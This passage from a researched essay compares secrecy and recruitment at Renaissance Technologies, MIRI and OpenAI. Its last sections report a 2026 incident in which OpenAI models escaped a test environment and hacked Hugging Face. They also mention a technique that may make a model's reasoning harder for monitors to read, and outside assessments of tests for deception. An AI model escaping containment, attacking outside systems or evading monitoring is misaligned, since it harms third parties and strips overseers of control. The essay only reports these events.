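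Renaissance's most obvious attraction is money. Its Medallion fund returned 38.5% a year after fees from the end of 1989 through 2006. The firm stopped taking new outside money for Medallion in 1993 and later returned nearly all of what outsiders had invested, so the fund's gains now go almost entirely to the staff. Simons told Teitelbaum that everyone, from managing directors to cleaners, received a percentage of the profits. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* puts the fund's total profit over 28 years at about $55 billion, or roughly $6.5 million a year for each of some 300 employees. Simons and a few others owned much of the firm, so the profits were divided very unequally, but even a modest share would far exceed the quarter of a salary that Stern's biologists gave up to publish.

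Other investment firms also pay well, so money cannot be all that Renaissance offers. Simons said he was proud of the firm's low staff turnover and credited it partly to how the firm pays people. He thought it made no sense to reward a single year's performance when some projects take years, and he wanted staff to hope that their colleagues would succeed. A share of the whole firm's profits gives researchers a reason to explain their results to colleagues, whereas being paid only for their own results would give them a reason to hide them.

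Renaissance shares information freely among its staff. New employees can read the files on its past strategies, including the ones that failed, and staff could walk into Simons's office when the door was open. In blog notes on Gregory Zuckerman's book about Simons, ishanjmukherjee traces this combination of external secrecy and internal openness to IDA, where researchers wandered into one another's offices to help. Most people at IDA also had the same title, "technical staff member", which AI companies have since adopted. According to MIT Sloan, Simons advised working with the smartest people you can find. Renaissance has about 90 PhDs on staff, so a clever idea there has a small but expert audience, as Clifford Cocks's did at GCHQ.

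Renaissance Technologies' *Quantify Your Future*, a recruiting brochure from about 2016, offers much of what a scientist would miss about a university, apart from publishing in journals and working with students. It advertises an "open scientific environment" and a campus-like setting near Stony Brook University, and says that applicants need no finance experience. A former technology chief told Teitelbaum that the firm based its computing power on need, regardless of budget, and its total processing power grew 50-fold between 1994 and 2000.

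Some people missed academic life anyway. Berlekamp led Medallion to a 55.9% gain in 1990 and then went back to teaching at Berkeley. "I got a lot more pleasure talking to academics than financial types," he told Teitelbaum. Robert Frey left in 2004, after 12 years, to teach at Stony Brook. Simons never entirely gave up publishing, and in 2007 he and a Stony Brook colleague published a proof in geometry. A firm with secrets in one subject can let its people publish in another, although few employees probably had as much freedom as Simons, the founder.

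Open files inside the firm also make losing a researcher more damaging. In 2003 Renaissance fired two researchers with doctorates, Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, after they refused to sign contracts that would have stopped them working for competitors. It then sued them, accusing them of taking trade secrets, which they denied. The lawsuit itself led to some disclosure, because the court's decision of July 2007, though heavily redacted, still contained information about three strategies the firm had explored.

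Renaissance's success shows that a very good research group can do without publishing, but not that a whole industry could. Sauermann and Roach found that some scientists don't mind giving up publishing, and Renaissance needs only about 90 of them. A frontier lab needs far more and competes for them with several other firms that want the same skills.

### A drug, a trading signal and a dangerous AI result

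The three firms could offer different terms partly because they had different things to protect. A drug company has to sell its product openly, so a patent owner can see an imitation and sue. A trading signal, which is a pattern that helps predict a price, would become public if patented, and nobody outside a rival fund could tell whether that fund was using it.

The value of a signal also shrinks as more people know it. Teitelbaum gives an example from Andrew Lo, an MIT finance professor. Suppose a share trades at $15.05 and a fund can see a large order to sell if the price falls to $15. The fund sells borrowed shares at $15.01. If the price touches $15, the large order pushes it lower and the fund buys the shares back for less. When many funds spot the same order, they compete for the same small gain until little is left. Shared strategies can also add risk. In August 2007 many computer-driven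 funds held similar shares and lost heavily when some had to sell at once.

A dangerous AI result is more like Renaissance's trading signals than Genentech's drugs, because the harm comes from other people using it, and they can do so in private. A patent would publish the method, and a lawsuit would come only after the harm, if a court could reach the user at all. Patents have not worked well even as commercial protection in AI. Google patented the transformer, and other labs built their models on it anyway. AI labs' embargoes delay publication as Genentech's rule did, but without the patent protection that made the delay worthwhile. A method published six months late is just as easy to copy.

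A few AI results resemble a drug discovery, which a company can publish once it has filed for a patent. If a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, the researchers can tell the maker, wait for a repair and then publish, since the finding does much less harm once users have installed the repair. Under a rule like Genentech's, a lab could start the repair process as soon as the result is ready and not let the people responsible take two years. Nothing comparable exists for a recipe for a pathogen, or for a training method that makes every developer's models stronger.

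For those results, a lab would have to rely on substitutes like Renaissance's, and the main one depends on the secret being profitable. A hidden training method can make money by giving the lab a better model to sell, and employees who own shares benefit too. A hidden recipe for a weapon earns nothing, so the lab would have to use other income to pay the researcher for her silence, or persuade her that the danger is real.

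Open discussion inside the firm is a smaller concession, but it is hardest to offer where the danger is greatest. Renaissance can let 300 people read its old strategies because a leak would cost it only money. A lab with a recipe for a pathogen would want as few people as possible to see it, and the researcher who found it would then work under the kind of rules that drove Condon out of Los Alamos.

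## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's secrecy policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with no product to protect, announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research secret, largely because its ideas might help other people build a dangerous AI. In the same post, it appealed for engineers to do work it would not describe in detail.

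Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He later decided this assumption was wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. From 2013 it concentrated on the problem's mathematical foundations and published papers on them. In 2017 it began a new programme, which relied more on writing software, to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains today's AI models. MIRI hoped that an AI built differently would be easier to understand and control.

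### Secret unless someone argues for release

MIRI called its policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018) defined this in *2018 Update* to mean that most results would stay inside MIRI unless the institute explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the default used by Gregory Breit's committee and the NSA, which had let a paper appear unless a reviewer objected.

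Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used two examples to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic computes with an upper and a lower bound for each number, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It does not make calculations faster, and Soares thought MIRI should publish discoveries like that as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its ideas would resemble. Soares thought it could take years to find out where an insight led, so he was prepared for very long delays.

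He acknowledged that the danger would be smaller if human-level AI was close, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI was close.

Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Soares wrote that people who expected to publish had "walls within their own heads" and shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. Researchers reported that their brainstorming went further at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only if someone wanted to release it. Oppenheimer had wanted Los Alamos isolated for a similar reason. The evidence that this worked at MIRI is the impressions of its own researchers,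 including Soares.

Although MIRI had nothing to sell, some of its reasons for secrecy were unrelated to safety. Writing papers took time, and Soares thought outsiders got little from MIRI's half-formed ideas. He compared them to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. He also wanted researchers to stop worrying about how their work looked to others. These are respectable reasons, but they would justify keeping harmless results secret too.

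### What MIRI offered engineers

Soares acknowledged that the policy had drawbacks, and the first he listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers. He promised to work hard to offset some of that difficulty. He expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full, including less feedback from outside scientists and more difficulty raising money.

Soares promised recruits work that might improve humanity's chances of survival, problems close to basic questions about intelligence, colleagues who took the mission seriously, and no grant proposals to write. They would also get quick, clear feedback, such as whether a program passed its automatic checks. He said salaries were more flexible than people assumed, but warned that MIRI was "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job".

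MIRI wanted programmers as good as Google's better ones, but it did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. Curious applicants could attend a four-and-a-half-day workshop, and MIRI helped some programmers take time off to study.

This was a sensible group to approach because most software engineers do not depend on publications to find their next job, so secrecy harms their careers less than it harms a young academic's. People who already feared advanced AI also had little reason to suspect MIRI of hiding results for profit. Some were willing to earn less. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor recalls choosing MIRI in 2015 over a machine-learning research job at Google, knowing that it meant a pay cut, because she thought the work was more important and the people interested her. MIRI was still publishing freely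 at that point.

### Half as many engineers as planned

In 2017 MIRI set a goal of adding ten research staff over the next two years. By its 2018 fundraiser it had gained two. Buck Shlegeris, who ran most of the technical interviews, predicted in November 2018 that MIRI would hire about ten engineers in the next year. It hired about five, including Edward Kmett, a leading figure among users of Haskell, the programming language in which MIRI wrote much of its code.

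Shlegeris did not blame secrecy for the shortfall. He said he had come to believe that small differences in ability led to large differences in output, so MIRI had to be choosier than he had first thought. It had few managers, and its engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on. It also preferred to get to know people through internships or trials before hiring them permanently.

He was well placed to know why MIRI turned people down, but much less likely to hear from programmers who never applied. Some of his reasons may also have been related to secrecy. An institute that shares little of its work has fewer chances to try out collaborators, as Soares had predicted, and must find another way to judge them. In the online discussion *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a critic complained that MIRI's website seemed to expect aspiring research fellows to do a lot of unpaid MIRI-style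 work before the institute would consider them. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that MIRI had plenty of money and was desperate for more useful research. But MIRI's research interests were so unusual that it would probably have struggled to find people under any publishing policy.

Shlegeris had to recruit for this work without being able to describe it. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a 2019 online question-and-answer session, he said that he spent about half his time on technical work, most of it secret, and that he could not answer many questions.

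### The end of the programme

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the new programme expected it to end soon. In December 2020, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, he wrote that it had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky was hopeful enough about the programme to keep it as their main work, partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought was left. Some staff left because the institute was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue parts of the programme or moved to new experiments. MIRI did not attribute any of the departures to the secrecy policy.

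Some of the institute's research was public. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses is true, and Evan Hubinger published a review of 11 proposals for building safe AI. These researchers could later point to this work. But the institute warned that its publications were unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so outsiders could not use them to judge the rest.

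MIRI then spent about two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said its aim was now to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

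MIRI had adopted secrecy for safety reasons, and it was now campaigning publicly for the same reasons. A campaign can explain why AI is dangerous without releasing technical results, so the change does not mean that MIRI regretted its secrecy. MIRI did not cite any drawback of secrecy as a reason for the change.

### What donors and outsiders could see

The most obvious criticism is that outsiders could not tell whether the research was any good. Soares conceded in 2018 that even insiders had to judge their progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations. Donors who read his optimistic account that year could not check it.

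Large donors funded MIRI despite the secrecy policy. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million, more than two-thirds of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and spent slightly more than $7.4 million. Soares had said that MIRI adopted the policy only once money was less of a constraint. An institute that depends on many small donors, or on grants awarded by scientific referees, might not have been able to afford such a policy.

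Another critic, in *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, accepted the idea of secrecy. The critic thought a central organisation that was open internally and closed to outsiders could let the best researchers share dangerous ideas safely, but that MIRI had not lived up to that potential.

### Secrets between colleagues

Some former researchers say MIRI was not very open internally either. Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, says MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. She also says people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when human-level AI might arrive, arguing that discussing it could make it arrive sooner.

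Soares remembered the rule's origin differently. He said that several researchers wanted closed projects and then argued at length over what each should hide, including who was on it. He said he told them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they could get back to research. Taylor answered that she had heard the rule from management at a meeting and had complained about it, and that MIRI might then have changed it. Her account covers the period before the 2018 announcement, so the open exchange that Soares promised that year may have been partly a fix for the problem she described.

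Taylor had a severe mental breakdown in October 2017, which she linked partly to an environment where ordinary acts like writing about AI could seem to endanger the world. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed her account of the causes, and she responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Her description of the rules does not depend on who is right about the causes.

The secrecy continued on a smaller scale after the main programme ended. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) is a conversation with members of a small team that Soares mentored from September 2022. Kwa says that Soares kept most of his own detailed ideas from the team because they lay close to ideas that could make AI more powerful. The team needed his approval to pass on what he did tell them. The project aimed to learn how Soares thought, so they could rarely tell which of their ideas he had not influenced.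 Sharing anything required a long discussion of where each insight had come from, and they mostly didn't bother.

Kwa concluded that the team had been "overly cautious" and should have shared more. When the team finally discussed its work with Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. This is the best evidence that losing outside feedback, which Soares had listed as a drawback in 2018, did real damage.

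A member of the team later roughly estimated the risk that had worried them. There was perhaps a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building more powerful AI. If it was, the chance of its spreading to the AI labs was about 15% if the team was careful and 50% if it talked to many people, for a total risk of about 2% to 7.5%. This person had once been more confident in some of the methods and would then have put the chance that they were useful at 45%, which would triple the total. Because a group of beginners was unlikely to make a breakthrough, even a modest risk of helping the labs could outweigh the good the group expected to do. But the team member admitted that nobody can reliably tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance on such questions, and the case for secrecy depends heavily on which is right.

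Soares replied that he thought some of his ideas might work, but was far from confident that any would. He also said that the team owed confidentiality to one of its own members, Vivek Hebbar, and to his judgement, though the others may not have known this. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment.

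### Finding the next job

The lack of a public record was the greatest risk for people with no doctorate or earlier research to fall back on, whom MIRI said it would accept.

The careers that are easy to trace went well. Shlegeris became chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Kmett became head of software at the chip company Groq. But Kmett was well known before he joined, and Shlegeris had met many people in the field through his recruiting, so their careers are a poor guide to what happened to beginners.

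Kwa's case is closer to the worry, although he did not complain about it. When he left MIRI after a year without results he considered impressive, he was looking for collaborators with a doctorate or two papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Someone who had done research only at MIRI would probably not have qualified.

### Why the failure is hard to blame on secrecy

Soares did not know whether the 2017 programme had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Outside critics might have caught a mistake in the theory or the execution sooner, as Shlegeris did for Kwa's team, but they could not have made the problem easier. Researchers who never saw the work cannot tell which explanation is correct.

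Publishing did not seem to produce success elsewhere either, at least by MIRI's standards. In 2020 its leaders were pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups, and in 2024 they said that the field had made little progress relative to what was needed. This is weak evidence, because MIRI was judging its rivals as well as itself, but it suggests that the same leaders would have given up on the programme even if they had published every result.

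The hiring figures are too small to support firm conclusions. A few people's decisions could explain the gap between ten engineers and five, and MIRI had no comparable period of open hiring for the same kind of engineer. Its recruits were also unusual, because many shared its view of the danger before they applied. A company that needs thousands of staff has to persuade many people who do not share that view.

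## OpenAI, 2015–2026

Unlike MIRI, which told applicants about its secrecy before they joined, OpenAI promised openness when it began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. In their launch announcement, the founders wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work and that the lab would share any patents with the world. Three weeks later, one of the founders, Ilya Sutskever, privately told the others that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building advanced AI. Until then, he thought, openness would help it recruit.

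### The email of 2 January 2016

Sutskever was responding to an email that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, had sent that morning to Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Hassabis warned that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous" and linked to an essay by Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who later disputed Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman.

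Sutskever replied with a summary of the essay's argument. It assumes a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too fast for anyone to react. It also assumes that a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. If OpenAI has published everything it knows, an unscrupulous group with enough hardware can skip the extra work that safety requires and finish first, and its AI then improves too quickly for anyone to stop it.

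The argument weakens if either assumption is false. In a slow takeoff, other developers would have time to counter a dangerous system with their own. If safety took no extra work, even a careless group might build a safe AI. OpenAI's leaders assumed something like a slow takeoff when they defended openness in public. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, in March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a fact-checker for *Wired* that many agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check".

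In his reply, Sutskever accepted the essay's conclusion. As AI got closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once someone had built it, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. Neither man suggested how they would know when to stop sharing.

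When Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission, OpenAI (2024) quoted the email to show that he had agreed to less openness. The main text cut the quotation off just before the bracketed words about recruitment, but the company printed the whole email at the end.

Profit doesn't explain the plan, because OpenAI had no product and no investors expecting a return in January 2016. But the founders did have a rival, and Musk wrote to Brockman that February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. Founders who think the wrong lab might win have a reason to withhold results from it, which they would see as a safety measure and others would see as competition. Hassabis was arguing against openness while his lab competed with OpenAI for the same researchers. In December 2015, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind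 was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers".

### What openness did for recruitment

The founders wrote the launch announcement with recruits in mind. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman three days before it appeared. In the drafts they admitted that the pay was low compared with other offers and hoped that the best people in the field would care more about the goal.

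On 20 November 2015, before the launch, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. He wanted researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. The rule amounted to prepublication review for a narrow class of results, and recruits would have known about it when they signed. In his reply, Musk criticised the company structure but not this rule.

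Some researchers accepted much less money to join OpenAI. In February 2016 Brockman listed the founding team's pay as $275,000 a year plus a stake in start-ups backed by Altman's investment firm. By Brockman's method of valuing the stake, it was worth roughly another $260,000. Facebook had verbally offered one founder, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. He gave up more than half of that, while the biologists in Stern's study gave up a quarter of their pay to be able to publish.

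Zaremba cannot have accepted less money for the right to publish, though, because the AI labs at Facebook and Google also published freely. Apple still kept its AI research secret, and Brockman noted that it was offering $550,000 in cash. "I don't think anyone good is saying yes," he wrote. He was a competitor and gave no reason, but his remark fits what professors were saying about Apple at the time. Openness in 2016 seems to have been necessary for a lab to be considered at all, while OpenAI's mission and its small group of well-known colleagues are more likely reasons for a pay cut.

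The pay cuts did not last long either. Musk told Brockman to "go higher" whenever a top researcher was at stake. The *New York Times* later found in tax filings that OpenAI had paid Ian Goodfellow, whom it hired from Google in March 2016, more than $800,000 for that year.

### From the charter to GPT-4

OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. Anyone who joined after that could have known to expect less publishing. OpenAI did not suggest in the charter that competition might also be a reason.

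Money had meanwhile become a bigger problem. In February 2016 Sutskever thought that OpenAI lacked key ideas and that top people would produce them. By July 2017 he was telling Musk that simple, early ideas had been right and had only needed modern hardware. The founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars, and in March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit. From then on, OpenAI had both safety and commercial motives for withholding results.

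| Model | What OpenAI published | What it withheld | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Size, design and test results; at first only a small version of the model | The full model, for nine months; the training data and training code | Misuse, such as fake news, impersonation and spam |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Size, design and the make-up of the training data | The model itself, which customers paid to use online | Easier control of misuse; income to pay for research |
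| GPT-4 (2023) | Test results and an assessment of its risks | Size, design, data, computing power and training method | Competition and safety |

GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose, was the first result OpenAI withheld for safety reasons. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that November. Many academics thought the company was exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others objected that nobody could check its claims.

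Outsiders also tried to rebuild GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had done so and planned to release his version, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI staff and others. That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a copy they had trained with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. Their release in practice ended the embargo about ten weeks before OpenAI released the full model. When OpenAI did so, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or there may never have been much to prevent.

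With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the method as well as the model. In its March 2023 technical report, it said it was giving no details of how it had built GPT-4 because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever, then chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change. Senior people at labs rarely say this on the record, and his statement is the best evidence that by 2023 commercial reasons for secrecy came before safety.

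When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach, Sutskever said the lab had been wrong to be open. His 2016 email shows that he had expected the change from the start. He may have meant that the lab had stayed open too long. But researchers who had joined because of the original promise might reasonably feel that he could have told them sooner.

OpenAI has since relaxed its secrecy somewhat, partly because of competition, which had earlier been a reason for secrecy. In January 2025, after the Chinese firm DeepSeek had released a strong model that anyone could download, Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI released its first downloadable language models since GPT-2.

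### Brundage, Kokotajlo and Cunningham

Most of the researchers who publicly complained about publishing limits did not build the models. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI for six years and helped write its study of the GPT-2 release, left in October 2024. He wanted to be independent, work on problems that affected the whole industry, and have more freedom to publish. He wrote that OpenAI was now so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him.

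Brundage accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its staff publish, and he had helped draft several versions of OpenAI's rules. But he said "the constraints have become too much". OpenAI replied that it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside industry, and it offered to help fund his new work. He has since founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

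Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI until he resigned in the spring of 2024, was harsher. He told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect". He thought the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term risks had left. OpenAI did not comment. Kokotajlo could not speak for the others' motives and was by then a prominent critic of the company, but Brundage's milder account supports him on the increase in review.

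The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. That December, Maxwell Zeff of *Wired* reported that, according to four people, the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote that his team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution" and ought to build solutions to the problems it raised. A spokesman said that OpenAI had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. In the month Cunningham left, OpenAI did publish a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which he co-wrote, though a usage study is easier for a company to publish than a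 forecast of job losses.

Safety would have been a weak reason for holding this work back. A forecast of unemployment doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and a paper on the risks of AI will not speed up a rival's training run. Such work counts as an information hazard only under Bostrom's wider definition, as information that could embarrass the firm. The charter had also promised to share more research of this kind. The three did work whose purpose was to inform people outside the company, so they had more to lose from review than an engineer who improves a training method and sees the result in a product.

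After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that publishes detailed forecasts, and Cunningham joined METR. Both continued their research, but they could not take OpenAI's internal data with them.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI also limited what people could say after leaving. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. It covered even criticism that revealed no secrets, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

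Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents with the relevant terms and Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from the promise. This was the quickest concession on secrecy that OpenAI's current and former staff have won, and it came after the terms had become public.

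On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. In the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, they asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and they wanted protection for staff who made confidential information about risks public only if other channels had failed.

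OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), and pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, credited the company with dropping the ban on criticism. But he said in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

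OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a paper on safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He linked his dismissal to a memo on weak security that he had shared with the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

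### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Two years later OpenAI dismissed three more people in a dispute over what staff may tell outsiders. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on Thursday 1 October 2026. Neither side has published the date of the dismissals. Both said they happened "last week", the three in an open letter posted on 8 October and the company in its reply on 9 October, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

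Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers, and Jasmine Wang managed a safety programme. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR as an independent investigator, and Korbak was its technical contact.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's 9 October statement, which called this "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI also said that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns.

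The three gave more detail. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they explained the conduct that they believed was at issue:

- Korbak had been in close contact with METR, at a time when OpenAI was still working out its policies for such an investigation. He said on X that the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
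- Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by the people who monitor them. He said that board members and senior executives knew of this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end her access, which it failed to do, and she opened a sensitive message by accident. She told the executive within minutes.

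They also denied being the source for a September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard a rumour about a board-level memo too, but OpenAI had never raised it with them.

It is unclear how much METR had to do with the dismissals. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link them to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But Noovo Info's *Licenciés par OpenAI, trois chercheurs l’appellent à ne pas créer d’IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story from the day before, reports that the company accused the three of passing sensitive information to an outside evaluation group, among others. The two accounts of the dismissals could both be partly true. Korbak might have sent METR something that a new rule prohibited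 while believing that the old practice still applied, but outsiders can't tell without the company's evidence.

The kinds of secrecy are also harder to separate in this dispute than in the earlier ones. A technique that makes a model more capable and its reasoning harder to read is a commercial secret, and it could also be an information hazard because other labs might copy it. But an outside safety assessor needs to know, above all, that the model has become harder to monitor.

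### Fear among those who stayed

Korbak and colleagues were more worried about the effect on the staff who remained. If conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for sudden dismissal, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to write down how staff may deal with outside safety groups. Wang told employees on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with such groups "could be next". Scientists at Los Alamos in 2000 had kept quiet about security lapses for a similar reason.

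Evidence that people have gone quiet is thin. It comes from the three, who had reason to believe it and could no longer see inside the company themselves. A research executive replied in an internal memo that he fully agreed with their recommendations on monitoring. Another employee, David Robinson, resigned around the same time, complaining of OpenAI's attitude to risk. On the other side, according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", the petition whose name popularised Wang's term "pacing". They signed before the dismissals, so the number is a baseline for later petitions but doesn't show how staff feel now.

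The three also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but it did not. On 16 November the company signed up METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to work on its premises, with protocols for discussions with employees and for publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

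Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. The written protocols may help with the problem Korbak described, since staff can now consult them before talking to METR, but they would also make it easier to dismiss the next person who breaks the rules.

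### What OpenAI's hiring can and cannot show

OpenAI kept growing throughout. It had 55 employees in July 2017 and about 770 in November 2023, eight months after it stopped describing how it built its models. When the board dismissed Altman that month, more than 700 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The company now employs several thousand people. It has lost staff to rivals, including more engineers to Anthropic than it has gained from there, but people clearly still want to work at OpenAI.

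A lab that withholds its methods can still recruit on a large scale, at least if it also has famous products, enormous computing power and very high pay. In 2016, Sutskever guessed that openness would matter for recruitment only in the short or medium term. That looks right, because by the time OpenAI began withholding its methods, it no longer needed a reputation for openness to be taken seriously.

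Secrecy may have hurt OpenAI's recruitment of researchers despite this growth. Many of the new employees sell, design or maintain products and would never have published. Nobody can observe how well an OpenAI of the same size and wealth would have recruited if it had kept publishing, and its leading rivals had also become more secretive.

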